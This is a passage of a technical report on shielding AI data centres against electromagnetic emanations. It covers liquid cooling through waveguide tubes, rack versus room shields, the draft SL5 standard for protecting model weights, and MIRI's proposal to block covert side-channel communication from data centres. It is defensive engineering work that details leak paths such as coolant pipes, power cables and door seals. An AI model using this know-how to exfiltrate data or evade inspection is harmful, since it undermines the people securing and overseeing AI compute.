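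The extra fan power is the airflow multiplied by the pressure drop, divided by the efficiency of the fans. Suppose a 10 kW server is eight rack units high and has honeycomb over its whole front and back. The air then passes through each panel at about 3.5 metres per second. With fans that are 30% efficient, and a pressure drop that rises in proportion to speed, the calculated cost is:

| Pressure drop assumed | Extra fan power | Share of server power |
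|---|---|---|
| NAVFAC's limit | 21 W | 0.2% |
| HSHI Honeycomb's lower figure | 97 W | 1% |
| HSHI Honeycomb's upper figure | 320 W | 3% |

The upper figure could be somewhat higher in practice, because the pressure drop tends to rise faster than the air speed once the flow becomes less smooth. Larger panels reduce the pressure drop by slowing the air. At 2 metres per second, the server would need 0.28 square metres of honeycomb for intake and the same for exhaust, almost twice the area of its front and back.

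If the fans have no spare power to make up for lost airflow, the air heats up more as it passes through the equipment. With 10% less air, the temperature rise grows from 15 to 16.7°C, so the incoming air has to be 1.7°C cooler to keep the outgoing air at the same temperature. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that each degree of cooling-plant temperature changes cooling energy by about 4%, so this would increase cooling energy by roughly 7%.

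Vent area becomes a serious obstacle for a whole rack. An air-cooled rack drawing 120 kW would need 6.6 cubic metres of air per second. At an air speed of 2 metres per second, that would require 3.3 square metres of honeycomb for intake and the same for exhaust, but the front of a typical rack measures only about 1.3 square metres.

A shielded room avoids most of this difficulty, even with air-cooled servers. The air can circulate inside the room, past coolers that transfer the heat to water, so the honeycomb only has to admit fresh air for the staff. The servers' fans work as they would in an ordinary hall.

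### Replacing the vents with pipes

Water carries far more heat than air in the same volume. The flow needed is:

m = P / (c · ΔT)

where m is in kilograms per second and c, for water, is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree. A 120 kW rack with a rise of 10°C therefore needs 120,000 / (4,186 · 10), or 2.9 kilograms per second. At 2 metres per second, that fits through a pipe with a bore of 43 mm. A 227 kW rack needs 5.4 kilograms per second and a 59 mm pipe, and a 600 kW rack would need one of about 95 mm.

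These figures suit the Rubin design, in which the coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. NVIDIA uses a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, which holds slightly less heat than pure water and so needs about 5% more flow.

The remaining vent area depends on the share of the heat that the liquid removes. The table gives calculated values for a 120 kW rack. The 80% row illustrates a hybrid system and is not a manufacturer's figure.

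| Share removed by liquid | Heat left in the air | Airflow at a 15°C rise | Honeycomb each way at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 kW | 6.6 m³/s | 3.3 m² |
| 80% | 24 kW | 1.3 m³/s | 0.66 m² |
| 98% | 2.4 kW | 0.13 m³/s | 0.07 m² |
| 100% | None | None | None |

Even the last 2% of the heat, 2.4 kW, is too much for a sealed rack to lose through its walls. A steel cabinet with about 9 square metres of surface loses roughly 40 watts for each degree above room temperature, so the inside would be some 60°C hotter than the room. A small fan and an air-to-water heat exchanger inside the cabinet would remove this heat without vents. But the water would have to be cool enough for the drives and transceivers, and 45°C may be too warm.

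In principle, Rubin removes the need for that heat exchanger. Its servers have sealed front panels instead of the perforated ones on air-cooled servers, which eliminates many of the holes a low-emission design would have to cover. But NVIDIA sealed the panels because the servers need no airflow, and a panel that keeps air out can still leak radio waves along its seams if it lacks conductive gaskets.

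Fanless racks also weaken an objection to using 100 dB enclosures for AI racks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes ways for inspectors to stop a data centre from secretly exchanging information with the outside. It notes that some enclosures already reach the 100 dB specified in NSA 94-106, but that AI racks would need complex treatment for high-power airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links. It therefore recommends cheaper enclosures around groups of eight racks, with air, water and cables entering through conduits that turn at least two corners, and radio jamming to hide what still leaks. Its example uses Blackwell racks, which have fans. Fanless Rubin racks would not need the airflow treatment, but their power cables and optical links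 would still need to be treated.

### Why water weakens a pipe's protection

A metal pipe blocks radio waves below its cutoff frequency. A liquid lowers that frequency because waves travel more slowly in it and have shorter wavelengths, so they fit into a narrower pipe:

f_c (liquid) = f_c (air) / √ε

Here ε is the liquid's relative permittivity, which measures how strongly the liquid responds to an electric field. For water at room temperature it is about 78, so the cutoff falls to roughly a ninth of its value in air. A pipe with a 25 mm bore blocks frequencies up to about 7 GHz when it holds air, but only up to about 0.8 GHz when it holds water. All known radio signals from GPUs lie between those two frequencies.

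Cote (2019) confirmed the effect in *Downhole RF Communication*, while testing whether oil-well drill pipes could carry radio signals to the surface. He filled a steel pipe of 102 mm bore with distilled water, put a small antenna at each end and found a cutoff of 193 MHz, compared with a calculated value of about 1.7 GHz for the same pipe full of air. His result implies a permittivity of 78 for the water, almost exactly the textbook value.

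Cote nevertheless concluded that liquid-filled pipes were unpromising for communication, while air-filled ones had significant potential. Water absorbs radio waves, which is a problem for drilling engineers trying to send signals through a pipe but helps a defender trying to contain them.

### Absorption in the coolant

How much water absorbs depends strongly on frequency. The next table gives the calculated length of 25 mm pipe that provides 100 dB of attenuation, using standard electrical properties for pure water at 50°C, about the average temperature of Rubin's coolant:

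| Frequency | Pipe full of air | Pipe full of water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GHz | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 GHz | 8 cm | 2.6 m |
| 1.7 GHz | 8 cm | 1.4 m |
| 2.6 GHz | 8 cm | 0.7 m |
| 5 GHz | 11 cm | 0.2 m |

The water-filled pipe shields least around 1 GHz, where the pipe no longer blocks the wave and the water does not yet absorb much of it. At 0.5 GHz, the pipe is still below cutoff and blocks the wave. At 5 GHz, it is far above cutoff, but the water absorbs the wave within a short distance.

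Between 1 and 5 GHz, pure water absorbs radio waves only about half as strongly at 50°C as at 25°C, so the high coolant temperatures that save energy on cooling also require longer pipes. Glycol and the salts in corrosion inhibitors should increase absorption, so these figures are conservative for a real coolant.

A water-filled pipe could meet the usual rule for air-filled waveguides and still provide little shielding. NAVFAC's specification requires a waveguide to be at least five times as long as it is wide, which in air gives about 160 dB of attenuation at low frequencies. A 25 mm pipe that just meets the rule is 125 mm long, and when full of warm water it would provide only about 5 dB at 1 GHz. For pipes, the specification also requires closed metal piping, which can make up for the shortfall.

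At the frequency where a pipe attenuates least, its attenuation per metre is inversely proportional to the square of its bore, so the 43 mm pipe for a 120 kW rack would need to be almost 8 metres long to reach 100 dB.

### Narrower tubes in parallel

The same square law makes narrow tubes very effective. A tube with a 6 mm bore full of warm water has a calculated attenuation of at least 670 dB per metre at every frequency, or 100 dB in 15 centimetres. A bundle of about 51 such tubes, roughly 65 mm across, would carry the coolant for a 120 kW rack at 2 metres per second.

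Together, 51 tubes can leak 17 dB more signal than one tube if their outputs are unrelated, or 34 dB more if they are in phase. Tubes 20 centimetres long would still provide 100 dB of attenuation in the in-phase case. The pressure drop is less than 5 kilopascals in each direction, and overcoming it takes about 55 watts of pump power for the supply and return together, which is under 0.05% of the rack's power. The narrow bores could collect debris, so the loop would need a good strainer.

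Manufacturers sell pipe fittings with honeycomb inserts that work on this principle. Faust and Aloi tested two commercial fittings in *Analysis, Modeling, and Measurement of Shielding Effectiveness for a Cylindrical Waveguide* (2018). Both had a nominal bore of 25 mm and were of the kind that carries coolant into a shielded test chamber. They mounted each fitting in a metal panel and placed antennas a metre away on either side. The open fitting had a cutoff of about 6.5 GHz. The one with the insert had a cutoff of about 25 GHz, although the maker's dimensions implied 30 to 32 GHz. They found that the insert's cells were uneven and wider than the maker had stated.

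Both fittings were full of air during the tests. Filled with water, the fitting with the insert would have a cutoff of only about 2.8 GHz. The insert is also just 25 mm long, which leaves little distance for absorption. The calculated attenuation of the whole water-filled fitting is about 30 dB at its weakest frequency, near 3.3 GHz. A buyer should therefore ask for a rating with the actual coolant in the pipe and for much longer cells. ETS-Lindgren's catalogue page *Waveguide Feed-through (Pipe Penetrations)* (2019) describes the company's fittings as suitable for non-conductive gases and liquids, but ordinary cooling water conducts slightly.

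Another option is an oil-like coolant, whose permittivity of only about 2 lowers the tubes' cutoff frequency by a factor of 1.4, compared with nine for water. But it carries less than half as much heat as the same volume of water, so the pumps have to move more of it. It also absorbs little radio-frequency energy, so the tubes would have to stay below cutoff over the whole frequency range. For protection up to 10 GHz, that requires a bore of about 10 mm.

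### Closed metal piping, hoses and connectors

A third remedy is to keep radio waves out of the water. If continuous metal surrounds the coolant from the shield to the cold plates, a signal from the circuit board cannot enter the pipe. For this reason, NAVFAC requires closed piping to have metal walls and electrical continuity at every coupling, through welded or threaded joints or flanges with conductive gaskets. When a technician opens an oversized pipe for maintenance, a metal cover must go over the opening.

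Liquid-cooled AI racks often depart from this. A rubber or plastic hose lets radio waves into the coolant along its whole length. A quick connector, which lets staff detach a server without draining the loop, has rubber seals that may interrupt the metal path. By the blog's count, a GB300 rack has about 450 quick connectors. NVIDIA's datasheet describes the Rubin trays as hose-free, but the coolant still passes through connectors where the trays plug into the rack.

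Joints deep inside a shielded rack or room matter less for shielding if the pipe through the wall blocks emissions well enough on its own. A sensible arrangement is to weld a bundle of narrow metal tubes into the shield and attach the hoses to its ends. The hoses inside then don't need to block emissions. Staff should be able to disconnect a server without opening the tubes in the wall.

The water can also conduct signals, as a wire does. MIRI estimates that a deliberate transmitter could send hundreds of kilobits per second or more through a thin column of treated water two metres long, despite its resistance of about 20 megohms. The estimate is theoretical, and a GPU's accidental emissions would usually be much weaker than the signal from a transmitter hidden in the plumbing. Grounding the water to the enclosure counters this kind of leak. In a metal pipe bonded to the shield, a voltage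 in the water drains into the wall within a few pipe diameters, so the tube bundle should suppress these signals as well.

The non-conductive break that NAVFAC wants just outside the shield applies to coolant pipes too. It stops currents on the metal but not those in the water, so the coolant has to pass through the bonded tubes before it reaches the plastic.

MIRI suggests a more drastic break, where the water falls through open air into a tank inside the enclosure. This also stops ultrasound, which travels well along water-filled pipes. Because the break adds an open tank and a second pump to the loop, it would be worthwhile mainly against a hidden transmitter.

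### Server, rack and room compared

A buyer can put the shield around each server, each rack or a whole room. For 1,152 Rubin GPUs, which Supermicro groups into 16 racks, the calculated requirements are:

| Shield around | Heat per enclosure | Coolant per enclosure | 6 mm tubes each way | Coolant pipes through shields, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each eight-GPU server | 24 kW | 0.6 kg/s | 10 | 288 |
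| Each rack | 227 kW | 5.4 kg/s | 96 | 32 |
| The room | 3.6 MW | 87 kg/s | About 1,540 | 2 |

The server row assumes 144 separate eight-GPU machines instead of NVL72 racks. In every row, each enclosure has a supply pipe and a return pipe, and each pipe ends in a bundle of tubes at the shield. Larger bundles need slightly longer tubes because leakage from more outlets can add together.

The thermal penalty is close to zero and about the same in all three cases, because the pumps push the same total amount of water through tubes of the same size. The number of penetrations differs much more. At server level, staff would break a connection at the shield every time they removed a machine, and any of the 288 fittings could come loose or be damaged. At room level, two large bundles serve all the servers, and staff can repair a server without touching them.

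Some operators will want a separate coolant loop on each side of the shield, with a heat exchanger between them. This keeps the outside water away from the servers, but the outside loop has to be a few degrees cooler, perhaps 41°C instead of 45°C. Outdoor radiators can cool the water to that temperature for most of the year in a mild climate, but the chillers would run longer in a hot one.

Low emission therefore does not inherently conflict with adequate cooling in fully liquid-cooled accelerators. It does in hybrid racks, which need either vents or an internal heat exchanger, and in air-cooled servers with their own shielded cases, which may use up to 3% of their power on extra fan work. High power by itself does not rule out a certified GPU server. The harder engineering task is building metal plumbing that keeps its electrical contact through years of repairs.

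### What anyone has built

No published test appears to cover a low-emission or military enclosure with kilowatt-class GPUs running inside it. The parts of such a design exist separately:

| Design | Power and cooling | What it demonstrates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Up to 227 kW, all liquid | Cooling without fans or air vents | An emission-security test |
| Iceotope chassis with four H200 GPUs | 3.5 kW, all liquid | Cooling a small GPU server with non-conductive fluid | An emission-security test |
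| Shielded utility building in Texas | 6.5 MW electrical service, radiators | Power, air and water entering a large shield | GPUs |
| Faust and Aloi's pipe fitting | No heat load | A higher cutoff with narrower cells | Liquid in the pipe |

NVIDIA says the Rubin rack is a commercial product in full production. The chassis, described in a data sheet from Iceotope (2025), uses 2.4 kW for its four GPUs and the rest of its power for processors, memory and drives. It is the smallest system in the table but the closest in form to what a maker of certified equipment would need.

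The Texas building is the best evidence that a shielded facility can handle power on the scale of an AI cluster. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility* (2023) describes filters for a 6.5 MW supply, air openings with waveguides for conventional radiators, and stainless-steel drains welded to the steel floor because nobody could reach them after construction. The 6.5 MW supply could run about 28 Rubin racks at 227 kW each, if none of it went to cooling or lighting.

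The pipe is the least certain part of the design because the tube lengths above are based on the textbook properties of pure water. Faust and Aloi cite limited measurements that McInerney and colleagues made in 1984 on liquid-filled waveguides up to 7.5 GHz, but leave their own liquid tests for future work. A laboratory could check the calculation cheaply, without any GPUs, by pumping a warm glycol mixture through a tube bundle in a shielded wall and measuring the attenuation from about 0.5 to 10 GHz.

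## Shielding each rack, as the draft SL5 standard asks

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that RAND, a US research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an SL5 system could plausibly thwart top-priority operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, state infrastructure and up to $1 billion.

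They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. There appears to be no later version. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026), part of an unofficial copy of the project's website, still listed version 0.1 on 4 June. The wording on emanations in the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* had not changed either.

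RAND considered only the theft of weights, partly because an engineer could memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model. This raises the standard for shielding, because researchers have recovered architectures from metres away but have barely begun to recover weights at that distance.

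### Shielded zones and shielded racks

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where staff and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Inside the Red Zones are Weight Enclaves, isolated networks for the systems that work directly with the weights of protected models. The main requirements that affect emanations are:

| Applies to | Requirement |
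|---|---|
| Every Red Zone | Radio-frequency shielding at the perimeter, dedicated power conditioning and no wireless devices |
| Weight Enclave systems that process protected models | Shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 |
| Accelerators in Weight Enclaves | Encryption of all data on the links between chips |

The draft gives no attenuation figure for the Red Zone. It refers builders to an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, under which some sites have no radio shielding and others have only foil walls. The only measurable shielding requirement is therefore the one for the racks, NSA 94-106, which specifies 100 dB of attenuation at most frequencies.

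Thiergart and colleagues do not explain why they want a second shield inside the first. One plausible reason is that a shielded room does not block signals from reaching a receiver inside it. The draft allows only the most thoroughly vetted staff into Red Zones unescorted, and always in pairs, but it also treats insiders as a threat. Another plausible reason is that a radio signal would bypass the draft's cap on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, which is meant to prevent a thief from copying the weights in a reasonable time even if other defences fail.

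Remote offices with access to the network are Red Zones too. A company could equip them with emission-certified desktop computers and screens, which are much easier to find than certified AI servers.

### Two citations that do not fit

The draft cites NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 for the construction of Red Zones, but this is the US laboratory test standard for equipment, and it does not specify how much a builder's walls must attenuate emissions. A strict auditor could also conclude from the citation that every server has to pass the laboratory test, which would mean the draft requires emission-certified equipment as well as shielding. The companion memorandum, TEMPEST/2-95, would fit better because NSA wrote it as guidance for installing equipment in facilities.

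NSA 94-106, which the draft cites for racks, is a specification for rooms. Its attenuation figures could apply to a rack, but parts of its test do not transfer well:

- If the two antennas for magnetic and electric fields are equally far from the wall, the inner one would be in the middle of a rack 60 centimetres wide, so testers would have to remove the servers first.
- A rack has so little surface that a single test location would satisfy the rule on spacing, apart from the tests at doors, vents and joints.
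- A rack full of coolant would fail the test for 10 megohms of isolation from the building.

The last problem is that water conducts electricity. At the conductivity MIRI assumes for treated water, the coolant in a 150 mm plastic section of a 227 kW rack's 59 mm pipe has a resistance of only about 55 kilohms, and the supply and return pipes together have about 27 kilohms. The rack could pass with its pipes drained, but it would lose the isolation once the operator filled them. A liquid-cooled room has the same problem.

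NAVFAC's May 2026 specification also covers facilities rather than racks, so a later version of the SL5 standard would need its own test for racks.

### Full or reduced attenuation

Thiergart and colleagues list several unanswered questions about physical security. They have not settled which TEMPEST zone class a Red Zone needs, or whether racks must meet NSA 94-106 in full. They also ask whether Weight Enclaves need isolation by rack, room or building, how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share, and whether a company can credibly accredit its own site, as the draft allows.

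Manufacturers already sell racks with different amounts of shielding. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* is an aluminium cabinet with built-in ventilation and, according to the company, up to 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. For its Red Edge enclosure, ETS-Lindgren (2026) quotes at least 80 dB up to 10 GHz, with treated entries for power, data and cooling and optional TEMPEST filters. Spectrum Control states a minimum of 60 dB for its *EMSEC Cabinets*. Holland Shielding's *Shielded Racks* data sheet lists NSA 94-106 among the applications, but this does not mean that the racks comply with it. A rating at 10 GHz does not establish compliance either, because NSA 94-106 has requirements down to 1 kHz.

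Whether a reduced specification is enough depends on how close an eavesdropper can get. The table gives the calculated distance at which the signal from a shielded rack falls to an acceptable level. The two Class B columns use Kuhn's criterion. The last column assumes devices whose unshielded signal would be acceptable at 1,000 metres, where the German Zone 3 begins. All three columns assume open space, with no attenuation from the walls of the room.

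| Rack shielding | One device at the Class B limit | 72 devices at the Class B limit, in step | 72 tested Zone 3 devices, in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dB | 0.6 m | 5 m | Under 1 m |
| 80 dB | 6 m | 54 m | Under 1 m |
| 60 dB | 63 m | 540 m | 8 m |

Confirming that the servers meet the Zone 3 class makes as much difference as 36 dB of shielding. An operator that has done this could use 60 dB racks if no eavesdropper can get within about 8 metres. An operator that knows only that its servers passed a civilian interference test would need the full 100 dB for a similar distance.

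The shielding around the Red Zone adds to the rack's own. If the zone's walls provide 40 dB, a 60 dB rack protects against an eavesdropper outside about as well as a 100 dB rack in an unshielded hall, though not exactly, because metal walls reflect some of the leakage back into the room. Inside such a zone, the 100 dB rack's extra 40 dB would help mainly against a receiver in the zone itself. Racks with less shielding are therefore reasonable if the operator specifies and tests the zone's attenuation. The draft does not yet require a specific level of attenuation for the zone, so racks that fully meet NSA 94-106 are the safer choice under version 0.1.

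### Where the boundary can run

A conventional eight-GPU server can have its own shield because the fast links between its accelerators stay inside the case and it can exchange data with other servers over fibre. A manufacturer could in principle certify the server as a single device.

The NVL72 rack has no such boundary around each server. It divides its 72 GPUs among 18 trays, and NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, joins the GPUs into what is effectively one machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST guideline, describes the usual arrangement, in which NVLink connects accelerators within a rack and an InfiniBand-type network connects the racks.

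VentureBeat lists NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU for the GB300 rack and 3.6 for the Rubin rack, or about 260 terabytes a second for all 72 Rubin GPUs. In NVL72 racks these links run over copper. If each pair of wires carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, a GB300 GPU needs 72 pairs, a tray of four GPUs needs 288 and the whole rack needs about 5,200.

To certify a tray alone, a manufacturer would have to stop stray signals from leaving on those 288 pairs. Filters would not work, because the data itself occupies a band up to about 50 GHz. There are two other ways to do it, and both are unattractive:

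- The manufacturer could replace the copper with fibre. A Rubin rack would need 1,296 optical transceivers of 1.6 terabits a second, counting both ends of each link. At an assumed 30 watts each, they would draw about 39 kW, or 17% of the rack's power.
- The manufacturer could surround every cable with metal and bond it to the tray at the connector. The cables would then become part of the shield, and technicians would break hundreds of contacts each time they removed a tray.

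The trays share power and cooling as well as data links. Mitchell (2026), in *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*, reports that the latest version of NVIDIA's rack design has coolant connectors that join automatically when a tray slides in, and a liquid-cooled busbar rated at 5,000 amperes. The busbar is a thick metal conductor that supplies power to the whole rack, so without a filter on each tray, a signal from one tray could travel along it to all the others.

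Encryption may not fully remove the difficulty. The draft requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send over links such as NVLink, and under the usual definition a line that carries only encrypted data is black. An eavesdropper could not read the partial results. But the timing of the traffic would still follow the model's layers, which could reveal the architecture. Signals from the unencrypted work inside the chips could also leak onto the wires, much as plain text leaked through the French embassy's cipher machine.

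The rack is therefore the smallest practical unit for certification. A tray may be able to run on its own, but a laboratory test of it would not cover the NVLink traffic it carries in normal use. NSA considers tests of single parts meaningless for this purpose, and BSI approves only complete device sets. A laboratory would need up to 227 kW of filtered power and matching cooling to test one Rubin rack. Under BSI's conditions, replacing a failed tray with the same listed model would require a short test of the whole rack. If a future system runs copper links between racks, the smallest practical unit will be more than one rack.

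A buyer who only wants to shield the rack faces fewer obstacles, because a shield does not need approval for what is inside it. But a Rubin system comes as a complete rack with its own busbar and data cables, so it would probably need a purpose-built shell rather than a standard 19-inch shielded cabinet. Such shells may become easier to design. Mitchell reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA contributed its Vera Rubin rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

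### Power cables, fibres and doors

The best place for a rack's power filters is before the supply reaches the busbar, where the current is lower. At 250 kW, the maximum for NVIDIA's design, the busbar carries 5,000 amperes at about 50 volts. A 400-volt three-phase supply delivers the same power at about 360 amperes per phase. The units that convert the supply to low voltage would then have to be inside the shield, and their heat would add to the cooling load.

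The filters have to be mounted through the shield's wall, with one set of terminals on each side. Otherwise, Currie warns, a radiated signal can bypass the filter and reach the outgoing cable directly. He considers signals on cables a more critical threat than radiation through space. His company sells filters, so he has an interest in that view, but the H200 measurements also suggest that the power supply deserves at least as much attention as the rack's walls.

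Fibre is easier, though shielding each rack greatly increases the number of openings because every link between two racks has to pass through both of their shields. Suppose a rack has 72 fibre tubes, each 10 mm wide and 50 mm long. One tube attenuates a 10 GHz signal by about 132 dB, but all 72 together can leak up to 37 dB more if their signals are in phase, which leaves 95 dB. Making each tube 2 mm longer restores the 100 dB. Cables with many fibres would reduce the number of tubes.

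The copper links inside the rack are a reason to test above NSA 94-106's upper limit of 10 GHz. At 50 GHz, a 3 mm gap in a door seal is half a wavelength long and can radiate well. Honeycomb with 3 mm cells, 15 mm deep, would attenuate signals at that frequency by about 84 dB, so the door is likely weaker.

A rack 2 metres high and 60 centimetres wide, with a door at the front and another at the back, has more than 10 metres of door seal. Sixteen racks have about 166 metres, compared with about 6 metres for a single room door. Opening a rack to replace a tray removes most of its shielding, so the operator must either stop all 72 GPUs or rely on the walls of the Red Zone during the work.

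APC Technology Group advertises a shielded security container for smaller computers, which runs unattended with its door closed and rolls out on a track for servicing from all sides. The same access would help with an AI rack, but rigid coolant pipes and heavy power cables would make the rack hard to roll out.

### One enclosure for eight racks

MIRI's May 2026 proposal for AI inspections puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight Blackwell racks. The copper NVLink connections stay well inside the shield, and so do the fibre links between racks in the same group.

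The enclosure is a simple structure with sheet metal on at least five sides and doors for maintenance. If the floor is not part of the shield, metal sheets also go under the racks. The enclosure needs about 68 square metres of steel 1 mm thick, which weighs roughly 530 kilograms and costs $310 to $445 as raw material. Most of the enclosure's cost comes from making it. To check for leaks, an inspector could switch on a transmitter inside and measure the signal outside, which is much quicker than taking the roughly 500 readings that a hall needs under NSA 94-106.

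MIRI estimates that all the defences for one group, including filters, sensors and jamming equipment, would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware, assuming $4 million per rack. The estimate covers parts at mass-production prices and is preliminary, because it comes from a three-week study. Much of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, because manufacturers now build them mostly to order and by hand.

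The proposal aims to limit a data centre's hidden communications to a few kilobits a second, not to prevent passive listening from outside. It can therefore avoid the complex treatment that an AI rack's airflow, power cables and fibres would need in a 100 dB enclosure, so these figures do not show that NSA 94-106 shielding is cheap.

The next table compares three places to put the shield in a cluster of 16 racks. The power figures are based on MIRI's count of 64 supply cables per group and an assumed four conductors per cable. For the room, the assumption is that there are two sets of the largest filters Currie's company makes and that all the power distribution is inside the shield.

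| Shield around | Enclosures | Power conductors to filter | Fibre links between racks that cross a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rack | 16 | 512 | All |
| Each group of eight | 2 | 512 | Only those between groups |
| The room | 1 | 8 | None |

A single shielded room has far fewer openings to treat and maintain than separately shielded racks. The one clear advantage of shielding each rack is protection against a receiver in the same room. This matters most in a shared data centre, where Lawfare points out that an attacker can walk in and plant a spying device near the target. A company with sole use of a well-guarded hall gains less from rack shields and could put the effort into shielding the room instead.

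### Other guidance for AI data centres

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 review by the Foundation for American Innovation, found that widely used standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. It recommends adapting an existing catalogue, such as NIST's SP 800-53, to AI. Thiergart and colleagues took that approach a month later in the SL5 draft. SP 800-53 already has a control for emanations, but it only requires organisations to follow national policy according to how sensitive or classified their information is. A private company's model weights have no classification, so the SL5 draft has to set the requirement itself.

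IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, similarly judges that current AI chips are probably poorly defended against attacks that measure electromagnetic or power emissions, and that secret chip designs make independent research difficult. It calls for government funding to harden the chips. Hardening would reduce the signal at its source, but new chips take years to develop, while an operator can shield a room around the chips it already has.

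NIST's work may eventually produce an official standard. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published for comment in July 2026, covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a related project. Shielded walls and power filters would belong mostly to that project. That month, a NIST workshop on AI data-centre security included a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for the less demanding Security Level 3 (NIST, 2026).

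RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design relies on strict partitioning, one-way data links and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that critical components behave as intended. RAND's summary does not mention emission control, but several features would make it easier. The software is fixed, so a test of the servers' emissions would stay valid for longer than in a research cluster where the workload changes every day. The shield would need fewer openings because connections are limited, and restricted physical access would give people fewer chances to plant a receiver or leave a door open. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

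## Why vendors rarely sell emission-certified AI servers

Emission-certified servers are fairly common, but certified AI servers are not. BSI's *Liste abstrahlgeprüfter Produkte nach dem Nationalen Zonenmodell* (2020) covers ten years of products approved for the German zones, including 62 pages of servers and network storage. A few contain graphics cards, but none appears to contain a data-centre accelerator, the kind of GPU that trains and runs large models. Specialist suppliers do not seem to advertise a certified server with one either.

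### What is on sale

These are the most relevant machines found in the German list:

| Machine | Approved class | Graphics processor | Power supplies | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro CSE-743 computer | Zone 2 | GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | Not listed | March 2020 |
| Dell Precision 3630 desktop | Zone 1 | GeForce GTX 1660 Super | Not listed | February 2020 |
| HP Z840 workstation | Zone 2 | NVIDIA K5000 and P5000 | Not listed | August 2019 |
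| HPE ProLiant DL380 Gen10 server | Zone 2 | Quadro P4000 | Two of 800 W | August 2019 |
| Dell PowerEdge R940 server | Zone 1 | None listed | Two of 1,600 W | October 2019 |
| HP c7000 chassis with six blade servers | Zone 2 | None listed | Six, rating not listed | June 2019 |

The RTX 2080 Ti is a gaming card that draws about 250 watts, compared with 1,800 watts for a current Rubin GPU. The R940's two power supplies total 3.2 kW, judging by their model number, while a Rubin server with eight GPUs draws about 24 kW.

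This list would not include an AI server approved since May 2020. BSI has since published *List of emissions-tested hardware in accordance with the national zone model* (2025), and Level A devices are listed separately in Allianz für Cyber-Sicherheit's *Hardware according to SDIP 27 Level A* (2022). NATO's *Certified TEMPEST Vendors* has 41 entries, none of them NVIDIA, Dell, HPE or Supermicro. It is also incomplete, because it lists companies rather than models and, according to the site, there is a backlog of approved products.

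Specialist vendors mostly offer office equipment. Spectrum Control sells certified desktops, laptops, screens, printers, video-conferencing systems and network switches. Its catalogue has no server category, but it offers custom designs. AYON CyberSecurity's *AY-7070-D1-L1 TEMPEST Level 1 Complete Workstation* has an Intel desktop processor and up to 1 GB of graphics memory. By comparison, the NVL72 rack described by Gigabyte (2026) has about 280 GB of fast memory for each of its 72 GPUs.

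Some certified "workstations" do little computing themselves. The Level 1 and Level 2 bundles from the US reseller Carahsoft contain a zero client, a terminal that displays the screen of a computer elsewhere, and that computer needs its own protection.

### Specialists that modify other companies' machines

A certified computer is usually an ordinary one that a specialist buys, fits with filters and shielding, has tested and sells under its own name. Electronics360's *Tempest PC meets military standards for applications where shielding is critical* (2020) describes a typical product, an HP or Dell desktop that Equipto Electronics repackages to meet Level A. Using a commercial machine keeps the price down.

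This is why the well-known computer makers are missing from the lists of certified suppliers. According to an NSA page archived in 2012, the agency listed each product under the company that made the low-emission version, not the original manufacturer. The German list likewise shows a testing company, such as GBS or Cordsen, beside each Dell or HP server.

Eurotempest's *Company Presentation* (2026) describes a larger version of the same business. The company measures thousands of office products and certifies a limited range of reliable ones. It can certify its own products at every NATO and EU level without a second test by an outside laboratory, a status it says few companies have. It reports delivering more than 40,000 certified products to defence and government customers in 30 countries. If that is the total since it started in 2008, the average is about 2,200 a year.

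The number of companies that make certified computers is well below the 41 on NATO's list. Eurotempest has two entries, Thales has three, and two more belong to companies that share Spectrum Control's website. Several others are defence contractors, which may certify mainly their own military systems. NSA has separate programmes for manufacturers and test services, and it certifies at least one company on NATO's list, Dayton T. Brown (DTB), for testing. DTB's *TEMPEST Services* reports over 100 TEMPEST programmes, on equipment ranging from computers to encrypted radios.

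The US market was once much larger. An older, undated NSA catalogue has 76 pages of endorsed and potential TEMPEST products and nine pages of test services.

### Government demand and government rules

Most customers buy certified equipment because a rule requires it. In Germany, the BSI requires testing and approval for products that process classified information. No comparable rule covers a private company's model weights, so an AI company has to decide for itself whether certified servers are worth the expense.

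But governments do buy AI servers, so weak private demand is only part of the explanation. Supermicro builds a government range in San Jose to satisfy US rules on domestic manufacture. StorageReview lists cybersecurity, engineering and healthcare among the range's intended uses. HPE sells a large AI system that runs without any connection to outside networks, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). These vendors advertise domestic manufacture and network isolation, but they do not seem to advertise emission security. Agencies may put such servers in rooms that already have enough distance or shielding around them, and so have no reason to ask for a certified version.

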